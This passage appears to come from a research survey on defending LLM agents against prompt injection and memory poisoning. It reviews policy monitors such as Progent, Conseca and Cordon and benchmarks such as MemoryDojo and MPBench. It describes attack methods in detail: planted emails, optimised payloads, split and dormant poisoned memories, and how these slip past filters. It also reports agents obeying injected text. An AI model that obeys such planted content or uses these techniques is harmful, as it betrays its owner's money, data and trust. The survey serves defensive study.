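Dongol's model does not cover systems with several agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to such systems and provides a version of AgentDojo for testing them. Dongol's model also does not give probabilities, such as an upper limit on how often an agent leaks. LLMbda's bound on leakage is a partial exception. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work on probabilistic proofs.

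The condition on when the model obeys may be the hardest to accept. An email could easily contain an instruction to try another tool if the monitor refuses a call, and agents routinely change course after an error. Dongol leaves the case of models that react to the monitor's decisions to future work. The fence would probably still block most of these attempts, because the withdrawn tools remain unavailable, but the proof doesn't cover this.

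### Agents that decide as they go

The largest group Dongol excludes is agents whose model chooses every call. These agents don't fix a plan before they read untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The basic loop described at the start works this way, because the model reads each tool result before choosing the next call. Dehghantanha uses the same loop as the standard picture of an agent and says it matches today's copilot products. OpenClaw's runtime also calls the model with a growing context. None of these works counts deployed agents, but most general-purpose assistants appear to fall into this class, so the fence theorem does not cover them in their current form.

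Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, including a database assistant, a booking assistant and a tool for screening job applications, and find that each could use at least one design pattern that restricts the agent. They think security requires these restrictions, and that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Even tasks on a computer screen allow some planning ahead. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the version based on FIDES completed a third of 60 tasks on the first attempt and two-thirds within five attempts, and the one based on CaMeL did about as well.

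Other tasks can't be fully planned in advance. A coding agent can't decide how to fix a failing test until it reads the error message, and an assistant investigating a complaint doesn't know beforehand which records matter. A plan can include branches for results the planner foresees, but many useful results are unexpected. If the agent plans again after reading them, untrusted text in them can influence the new plan.

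Proofs exist for agents of this kind. LLMbda's noninterference theorem covers any loop that a developer writes in the language, and FIDES has a theorem for one particular agent loop. But the labels soon mark everything as untrusted, and the monitor blocks useful calls. A system called tacit instead uses Scala's type system to control what generated code may do with data. It runs a single loop with no separation between planning and execution. Garby and colleagues report that it resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials on AgentDojo, although it has no machine-checked theorem about the whole agent.

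For the owner's assistant, it may be best to let the model explore freely while it can only read, and to require a fixed plan and exact approval for payments. The rule separating the two has to define which tools count as harmless and which arguments a payment may take, and it may need to change with each request.

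## Deciding what an agent may do on each task

### No app and no developer

Somebody has to write the policy that a reference monitor enforces. On an Android phone, the makers of the operating system define a list of permissions, the developer of an app picks the ones it needs, and the user sees them when installing it. Because the app is a fixed program with a few purposes, an analyst can also read its code and question a permission it doesn't seem to need, such as a torch app's access to the user's contacts. Phones therefore approximate least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the permissions its job requires.

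An agent has no developer in this sense. Its owner types a request and the model chooses the steps as it runs, so nobody can inspect the program beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the request often leaves much unspecified. The agent acts through the owner's logins, which allow everything the owner can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

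Christodorescu and colleagues work through two requests to a browser agent with access to a user's GitLab account. The user first asks it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, and then to summarise the same issue. The permissions differ, although both requests concern one web page:

| Permission | Comment on issue 745 | Summarise issue 745 |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
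| Open another issue that 745 depends on | No | Perhaps |
| Use anything else in the browser session | No | No |

If the old permissions carry over to the second request, the agent can still post while it reads strangers' remarks for its summary, and a remark telling it to paste something private into a comment might work. Clearing the context and writing a new policy is secure, but the agent forgets what it learned during the first request. If the agent keeps the context and a model uses that context to write the new policy, text from the issue may influence the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues think the solution lies in policy languages that software can analyze to work out how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges.

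Leftover permissions are a bigger problem for agents that run for months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

### A policy written from trusted text

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. Conseca gives the model the request, the tool documentation, and any other context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but never the body of an email. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, any conditions on the arguments, and a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. If it refuses a call, it sends the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

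In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work email and answer anything urgent. The policy forbids deleting mail and allows sending it only from Alice to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject. But a deterministic check can enforce a mistake. The stated reason for the recipient condition is that recipients must be on Alice's list of work contacts, but the condition only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would also accept an outsider's address at a domain such as work.com.example.net. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on expert reviewers, perhaps automated ones, to check that the reasons match the conditions.

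For the supplier payment, a developer could give the policy model the owner's supplier records so that it can limit payments to accounts on record.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 invented office tasks. Averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. With no policy, the agent did so even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is weak evidence of security, but the agent completed about as many tasks with Conseca as with the permissive fixed policy, which didn't block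 the forwarding.

Conseca has trouble when the task is described in untrusted text. If the owner tells the agent to do whatever a manager asks for in an email, the policy model has to decide which tools to allow without reading that email.

### A policy that changes during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. In simplified notation, a policy for paying invoices might be:

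```
forbid pay          when amount > 5000
allow  pay          when account in [accounts on record]
allow  search_mail  when query = "invoice"
```

Progent gives forbid rules priority over allow rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the agent gets an explanation and continues, the user decides, or the run stops.

A language model writes the first policy from the owner's request and the list of tools. After a tool call, it may propose a new policy based on the result. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

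$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that only narrows the policy $P$ takes effect immediately. Any other change would allow at least one call that $P$ does not, so Progent treats it as an expansion, which an approver must accept first. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the policies, so a hostile email can't influence the result. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

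Their main example is a task that Conseca would struggle with. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools, which the approver must agree to. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts Slack messages to that name, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this leads the policy model to propose letting the agent send email, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

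In the GitLab case, removing access to the comment box would take effect automatically, while adding a linked issue would need approval.

Monotonic confinement limits how much the agent may do, but it doesn't ensure that the policy is right. Suppose the current policy allows payments to any account, and the fraudster's email convinces the policy model that the supplier now uses only the new account. Restricting payments to that account narrows the policy, so the change takes effect without approval. The policy would then block payments to the supplier's real account and allow payments to the fraudster's.

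Shi and colleagues have revised their paper, so published figures for Progent differ. In the current version, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of simulated agents, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Utility changed little on either benchmark. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy model, and the approver accepted every expansion of the policy. When the first policy stayed fixed throughout the task, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest attack success rate of the automatic settings, and careful human review reduced it to zero.

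If the approver accepts everything, the solver's check doesn't stop any expansion. The 1.0% figure therefore depends on what the policy model proposes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results could lead the update step to relax the policy. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on this step, including an automated search, and found only a marginal rise in attack success. These are the developers' own results, and other researchers have since retested Progent on AgentDyn.

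Progent also can't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task needs. For example, an attacker might use a web page to persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid ones. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks out of scope and excluded two of them from their AgentDojo tests.

### Rules for an agent that clicks

Progent can check a payment call because the tool's name and arguments have a clear meaning. Many browser agents have only general tools such as clicking, typing and scrolling. A rule allowing a click at position (246, 1023) would be useless, because the same click could open an email on one page and delete it on another. Christodorescu and colleagues call this mismatch between the rule and the action a semantic gap.

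Banning particular actions doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which text on a GitHub page told an agent to collect the user's private email address from Hacker News. They found that blocking direct navigation to the site wasn't enough, because the agent could search for it on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the web requests that the browser sends. The shop receives an order as a request to a recognisable address, however the agent gets to the checkout button. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to named actions, such as ViewCart and PlaceOrder. The website or another trusted party would also provide ready-made policies, such as one that allows orders up to a chosen amount. A language model receives only the user's request and these policies. It picks the smallest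 set that covers the task and fills in details such as the spending limit. After the user confirms the selection, a browser extension enforces it and blocks requests to unrelated sites.

Even a spending limit can be too loose. An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per order could place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 tasks from shopping, travel and programming sites. The three models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors granted more access than the task needed, and the user would have to notice them when confirming.

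To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts to attack GitLab, such as by deleting projects and stealing access tokens, while the active policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12, but each one needed an action that the policies forbade. An agent with permission to comment on issue 745 could still post a secret there, because ceLLMate doesn't check what the comment contains.

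The extension made page navigation 7% to 15% slower, a small delay compared with the time the model takes to respond. Getting websites to write and maintain sitemaps may be harder. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs for GitLab by hand, and ceLLMate gives little protection where a sitemap is missing or wrong. It also handles only single requests so far, so it does not yet solve the problem of the change from commenting to summarising.

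### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to limit which abilities any agent may combine, whatever its task. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. EchoLeak depended on all three. The supplier fraud steals money instead of data, so an agent with no access to private data could avoid the trifecta and still pay the fraudster.

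Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can make agents reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. A 2025 commentary, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, welcomes the rule as a hard boundary and criticises people at AI companies who still claim that prompt injection can be fixed.

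Both rules exclude many useful agents. Meta's example, an email assistant, reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Meng and colleagues point out that browser agents meet all three of Willison's conditions with only their basic tools. The business owner's assistant could comply with Meta's rule by preparing payments for the owner to send, but the owner would then have to do part of the job.

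The Rule of Two also permits some dangerous agents. An agent that reads strangers' text and can post publicly could publish abuse in its owner's name, even without access to anything sensitive. Yet Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "safe". Applying the rule to one session at a time leaves another gap. If the assistant saves the fraudster's account number in one session and sends money to it in the next, each session has only two of the properties, unless the software treats the saved note as untrusted input.

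### When people approve actions

Meta's exception and Progent's expansions both rely on people checking what they approve. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite earlier research suggesting that repeated confirmations tire users and lead them to grant too many permissions. Progent reduces this burden, because only 6% of policy updates in its AgentDojo tests were expansions that needed approval.

None of these studies measured how often real users approve an agent's request without checking it. Progent's manual test assumed a careful reviewer who, for example, would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Its other tests simulated a user who accepts everything. Attack success differed by only one percentage point between the manual test and the others, but in both cases the policy model had already selected which permissions to request. Careless approval would probably do more harm in a system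 that sends every proposed payment straight to the user.

Some products now ask users for permission less often. Willison reported in 2026 that auto mode had become the default on several paid plans for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this mode, software makes many of the permission decisions that the user would otherwise make.

Another way to reduce requests is an allowlist of commands the agent may run without asking, but this can fail, as a flaw in the code editor Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) shows. Some commands built into the shell, the program that runs typed commands, could run without approval even though they weren't on the list. Injected instructions could use them to change settings that other programs read, and a command on the list could then do something harmful. Approving the exact text of each call, which Dongol showed to be safer than approving a tool, would not have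 solved this by itself, because the approved command's effect could change while its text stayed the same.

### Holding actions until the task is checked

Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that develops over several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they could send the key, or information derived from it, to people who shouldn't have it.

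Cordon treats the task as a transaction, an idea from databases. While the agent works, its file changes go into a temporary copy that the agent can read but that doesn't affect the real files. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records how each result depends on earlier ones, then checks the whole task before anything takes effect:

$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

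$T$ is the transaction, and $C_t$ combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time $t$. $E$, $W$ and $D$ are the sets of external actions, file writes and file deletions. Cordon can commit the transaction only if it satisfies $C_t$, its external actions are still in the outbox, and its file changes can still be undone. Otherwise, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the external actions. A new task starts a new transaction, so permission to comment on issue 745 shouldn't carry over to the summary.

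Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks that led to a harmful action. An undefended agent carried out the action in all 45. Defences adapted from existing methods stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The same team designed the tasks and adapted the competing defences, so independent tests might show a smaller difference. When the user approved every risky transaction, the average task took 31 seconds, compared with 26 for the undefended agent. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

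Cordon also undid local mistakes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task resumed correctly in all 15 trials. The basic restore command in Git, a tool programmers use to track and restore files, was less reliable. It left a median of 73 differences because it doesn't remove files that Git isn't tracking.

External actions are much harder to undo. *POLAR* (2026) cites a definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. Deleting a file in Cordon's temporary copy is therefore reversible, but emailing a secret is not, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. When an action can't be reversed, some systems use compensation, a later action that partly makes up for the first, such as a refund. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails.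 STRATUS has an agent that undoes recorded steps. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run.

Cordon's outbox prevents some of this damage by delaying external actions, but some actions can't wait. For example, if the assistant needs a supplier's answer to continue, it must send its question before the task is complete. Cordon also can't guarantee a rollback for tools whose effects it can't observe, so it either blocks them or records that they fall outside its protection.

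In the supplier fraud, Cordon would hold the payment in the outbox until the final check. Its data-flow rules prevent secrets from leaving without authorisation and untrusted input from changing sensitive local files, but the payment does neither. The check would stop the payment only if the owner's permission were limited to the account on record. If the payment went through, Cordon's records could help trace the account number to the fraudster's email, but the owner would still have to try to recover the money through the bank.

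## How hostile content enters memory and spreads

Most of the permission systems above check a single request, task or session at a time. An attack through memory can span several, as when the assistant saves the fraudster's account number in one session and sends money to that account in a later one.

### From one email to a later payment

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this path with two operations, one for writing and one for retrieval. Let $\tau_t$ be everything that happens in session $t$, including the owner's request $x_t$, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final reply. When the session ends, the memory system updates its state from $M_{t-1}$ to

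$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The write operation $U$ can be anything from saving a transcript to having a language model extract facts and merge them with older ones. At the start of a session, the system retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new request,

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

and adds $c_t$ to the model's context along with the request.

The attacker acts only once, appending a text $p$, called the payload, to one tool result $o$ in one session, so the agent reads $o \Vert p$. Every later session is ordinary work. For the supplier fraud to succeed, $U$ must save the new account number, later updates must keep it, $\rho$ must select it when the owner asks for a payment, and the model must then use it.

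Yang and colleagues measure the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, which can be called later-task reach. In those sessions the payload can act only through memory, so

$$\text{later-task reach} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{agent acts on it} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the memory system never saves the payload, the first factor is zero. A saved payload can also stay in memory for months without effect because no request retrieves it.

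### What makes an agent save something

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways hostile content can enter an agent's long-term memory. Most obviously, the agent may follow an instruction in its context to save something. Many system prompts also tell the agent to save whatever seems important, and the model may decide that a supplier's new account number qualifies. When the context fills up or a session ends, the software may have the model condense the conversation into notes, a step called compaction. An attacker can repeat a claim so that it looks important enough to be included in the notes. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, and a bad step in the task can become part of that procedure.

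Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attacks that use these routes, and ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both using the model gpt-oss-120b. On average across attack types, hostile content entered memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it influenced a follow-up session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

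The difference between HERMES and OpenClaw comes from the software around the model. HERMES has a looser rule about what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily reach. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas in OpenClaw an old note reaches the model only if the model calls a search tool.

The gap was widest for attacks, such as the supplier fraud, that state a plausible false fact without giving a command. These entered memory 8% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. OpenClaw's model evidently required stronger prompting before it saved anything.

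Dash and colleagues conclude that eager writing and retrieval help both the agent on long tasks and the attacker. Their experiments support the claim about the attacker, but they didn't measure how much HERMES gains from its memory, so the results don't show what an owner would lose by switching to more cautious settings. The tests also used only one model, and for email, Slack and web pages they gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, which is a clearer format than most agents receive.

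### Five designs for memory

MemoryDojo keeps the agent fixed and varies the memory system. It combines AgentDojo tasks into 155 trajectories, each with 3 to 60 sessions that share one memory. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each run, the attacker can insert one payload, usually in the first session, to make the agent do something such as transfer $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel.

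The five systems store the same session differently. A-MEM writes a note about each session and links it to related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them, and answers a search with facts from the graph. Mem0 has a language model extract short facts. Memora also extracts facts, but keeps a link from each one to the original session and can retrieve both. Letta has searchable archives plus a core block of text that is always in the context.

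The table gives percentages for the 93 trajectories that stay within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. The last column is for payloads that Yang and colleagues optimised against each memory system.

| Memory system | Payload saved | Payload retrieved in later sessions | Later-task reach | Later-task reach, optimised payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
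| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Four of the five systems saved some version of the payload almost every time. Mem0 did so less often, probably because its extraction step drops or generalises some of what it reads. Once the payload was stored, whether it came back depended mostly on how each system retrieves memories. A-MEM returns whole session notes, including the payload. Graphiti often stored the payload but returned only facts about relations. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored session contained the payload word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it.

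Even when the memory system returned the payload, the agent usually ignored it, acting on about a quarter of retrievals in four systems and 14% in Mem0. An attacker can make the payload more effective by revising it. Yang and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of each memory system and had it revise the payload over several rounds, testing each version on a separate set of invented tasks. Later-task reach rose in every system, by 2 to 31 percentage points. Letta returned the optimised payload only slightly more often than the original, but the agent acted on it in 64% of the sessions where it appeared, up from 24%.

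After optimisation, the agent obeyed the payload less often in the session where it arrived with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, and only slightly more often with the other two. With Graphiti, the attack's immediate success rate fell from 23% to 4%, while its reach into later tasks increased. Someone monitoring only the sessions in which outside text arrives would have thought the attack had become weaker.

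Letta's results show the effect of a permanent core block. The original payload affected at least one later task in 17% of trajectories, and 15% of all later tasks. Because these figures are so close, the payload must usually have either failed completely or affected nearly every task that followed. In A-MEM, by contrast, it affected 46% of trajectories but only 21% of later tasks. A-MEM's pattern is worse for the owner in the supplier fraud, which needs only one payment to succeed, but an attacker who wants to bias every answer would prefer Letta's.

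The ranking also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the payload in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models tested, which is some evidence that its design helps. However, the five systems also return different amounts of text, and Yang and colleagues compared them as whole systems, so the experiment can't show which feature is responsible. They also didn't test any defences.

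### How one record becomes several

A payload can influence later sessions through the entry that first stored it, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also do so through other entries if the memory system writes the payload into new ones or adds it to old, harmless ones, which they call propagation.

Hostile content usually starts to spread when the agent retrieves it and acts on it. Suppose the assistant finds the fraudster's account number in its notes and pays an invoice to that account. At the end of the session, it saves a record that it paid the supplier there. Memory now holds the original claim and a record of a real payment that seems to confirm it.

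With the original payloads, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one such descendant, depending on the memory system. With optimised payloads, between 37% and 63% did. Most of those sessions also retrieved the original entry. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction looks like an established practice when it appears in several entries, which would explain why agents acted on optimised payloads more often. However, the experiment shows only that agents retrieved descendants more often and acted on the payloads more often under the same conditions.

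These figures may be low for some real systems. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved notes out of the session record it passes to $U$ so that old memories aren't automatically copied into new ones. A product that saves the whole context, including retrieved notes, would store another copy of the payload each time it was retrieved.

Hostile text can also return to the context indirectly. In one Memora run, the search found only harmless facts, but one of them linked to the session that contained the payload, and Memora added that session to the context. A check on the search results alone would have missed the payload.

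Reusable procedures may be the worst place for a bad record. HERMES revises its saved procedures as it uses them, and Dash and colleagues point out that it treats any step that ran without an error as a good one. A step that sends a copy of each invoice to an outsider runs without errors, so later revisions may build on it. MPBench didn't follow procedures for long enough to measure this.

### Competition from ordinary records

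An agent that has worked for its owner for a year has far more in memory than a new test agent. To see how much this matters, Yang and colleagues ran 31 longer trajectories that mix all four kinds of work, with and without about 48 harmless conversations already in memory.

The history made the attack much weaker. Later-task reach fell from 8.2% to 4.7% in A-MEM, from 8.4% to 5.3% in Memora, from 6.4% to 2.6% in Mem0 and from 2.7% to 1.5% in Graphiti. In Letta it fell from 14.3% to zero, perhaps because the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core block. The memory systems still saved the payload about as often as before, but it competed with more memories when they searched for relevant ones.

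These rates are low per task, but an agent does many tasks. In Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one session in 45% of the runs with a full history.

Early work on memory attacks, such as AgentPoison in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly into the agent's memory, which few outsiders can do. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption with MINJA, now one of the best-known attacks on agent memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory, such as a hospital's records assistant. The agent saves past questions along with its reasoning and uses them as examples when similar questions come up.

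In an attack tested by Dong and colleagues, the attacker asks an agent about one patient and adds a remark that leads it to look up a different patient. The agent saves its reasoning, including this false link between the patients, to memory. The attacker repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, until memory holds an innocent-looking question paired with reasoning about the wrong patient. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves that example and copies its reasoning. Across three kinds of agent, the attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

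Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical records agent under more realistic conditions. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B, in line with the original results. When memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and zero, respectively.

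The attack's success rate also depended on how many records the agent retrieved. When that number rose from three to ten, the rate recovered to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. Memory by then held six legitimate records and at least four planted ones, so the agent may have been retrieving nearly all of them.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system holds so many records that MINJA would rarely work. That may be right for a patient whom doctors ask about every day. But their test covered one pair of patients and two small models, and it found similar records by counting the letters that differ between two questions, which is cruder than searching by meaning. The two correct records about the same patient probably protected the agent, because they were the closest competing matches. An assistant with thousands of notes may have only one or two about a supplier it pays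 twice a year, so a malicious note about that supplier could face little competition.

MINJA also needs a memory shared by several people. The owner of a personal assistant is much less exposed to it, unless someone takes over the owner's account. The larger risk for the owner is still a document or email from outside.

### Records that look harmless when the agent saves them

An obvious defence is to check each record before it goes into memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this on 1,227 cases that they had reviewed by hand, with ten language models and three kinds of memory. The cases come in three levels:

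- **Single-record attacks** put one openly false or hostile record into memory, such as a wrong address for a company's server.
- **Split attacks** spread the claim over several records that are each plausible and harmless alone.
- **Dormant attacks** store a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

In a split version of the supplier fraud, an attacker might send one email mentioning that the supplier has opened a second account, another weeks later saying that this account is for invoices from abroad, and a third giving the account number. None of the emails contains a request to change anything. The assistant combines the details itself when it has an invoice to pay.

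A filter at writing time judges one record $m$ and gives a verdict $f(m)$. The harm depends on a different function,

$$h(\{m_1, \dots, m_k\},\, q)$$

where $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are the records that the agent retrieves together and $q$ is the later request. When the filter runs, some of those records may not exist yet, and nobody has made the request. The filter could reject every record that might be dangerous in some combination, but then it would reject most useful records as well.

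The table shows how often the stored records changed the agent's answer to the one the attacker wanted, as percentages averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single-record | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language-model judge before writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
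| Combination of defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check, which compares a new record with what memory already holds, removed about nine-tenths of the successful single-record attacks, but a little over half of the split ones and almost two-thirds of the dormant ones. Gao and colleagues call this weakness a structural blind spot.

The term is a bit strong for dormant attacks. The full instruction is in the record from the start, and a careful reader may well find it odd that an outsider gets a copy of every monthly report. The language-model judge cut dormant attacks by three-quarters, about the same proportion as single-record ones. But a filter can't observe the harm, because the record has no effect on the agent until its trigger comes up. The argument is stronger for split attacks, since there may be nothing wrong with any of the individual records. The filters still stopped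 more than half of these, perhaps because one fragment usually has to contain the attacker's address or account.

Split attacks work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together. This explains why preferring reliable sources at retrieval worked better against them than either filter, although it did almost nothing against the other two levels. When write-time filters were active, the agent failed to retrieve the complete set in 39% of split cases. When it did retrieve the complete set, the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

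The combined defence reduced the average attack success rate over all cases from 63% to 11%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks. However, the main comparison used the benchmark's fixed attacks. An attacker who knew about the filters could reword the fragments until they passed.

Two other experiments suggest that such filters are fragile. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench's attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or other recognisable patterns, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks didn't help. Retraining made PIGuard, a smaller detector, nearly as good at catching the inconspicuous attacks as the obvious ones, but it caught fewer than half of either.

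Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a language model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 records, each with a score of 1.0, and 54 of them were attacks. Raising the threshold couldn't have fixed this, because the hostile records had the same score as the genuine ones.

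### Sleeper attacks on commercial assistants

The benchmarks above mostly use research agents, but *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied the models behind well-known assistants, in setups that imitate each product's prompts and memory tools. In the paper's attack, called sleeper memory poisoning, the user asks the assistant about a document that an attacker has altered. The document leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user, for example that they prefer a certain brand or always want files uploaded to a certain site. The memory has no effect until the user makes a related request.

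Pulipaka and colleagues used one language model to write a reusable template for the hostile text and another to criticise the template's failures, until it worked with many documents and false memories. They tested 500 false memories meant to change what the assistant says and 200 meant to change what it does. They also measured the effect of stored false memories separately, by placing them directly into a pool with ordinary ones and giving the assistant new tasks.

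| Model | Saved, memories about what to say | Saved, memories about what to do | Acted on once retrieved, related agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for rarely saving the memories about actions and for often refusing openly where other models just ignored a failed attack. But once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. The models treated a stranger's document with much more caution than their own notes, which is reasonable if the notes are accurate.

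When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the false one for at least 90% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones. An attacker can raise the odds of retrieval by wording the memory like the requests the user is likely to make. With related requests, the full attack, from document to action, succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time for memories about what to do, depending on the model, and between 41% and 74% of the time for memories about what to say.

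The software around the model accounts for part of these results. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude-style or Gemini-style setup. Most models also saved fewer when a separate program decided, after the conversation, what to remember.

Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. An automatically optimised warning reduced successful writes of the first kind of memory to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even against an attack adapted to the warning. On Kimi K2.6, the same warning cut the rate from 95% to 6%, but the adapted attack raised it to 65%.

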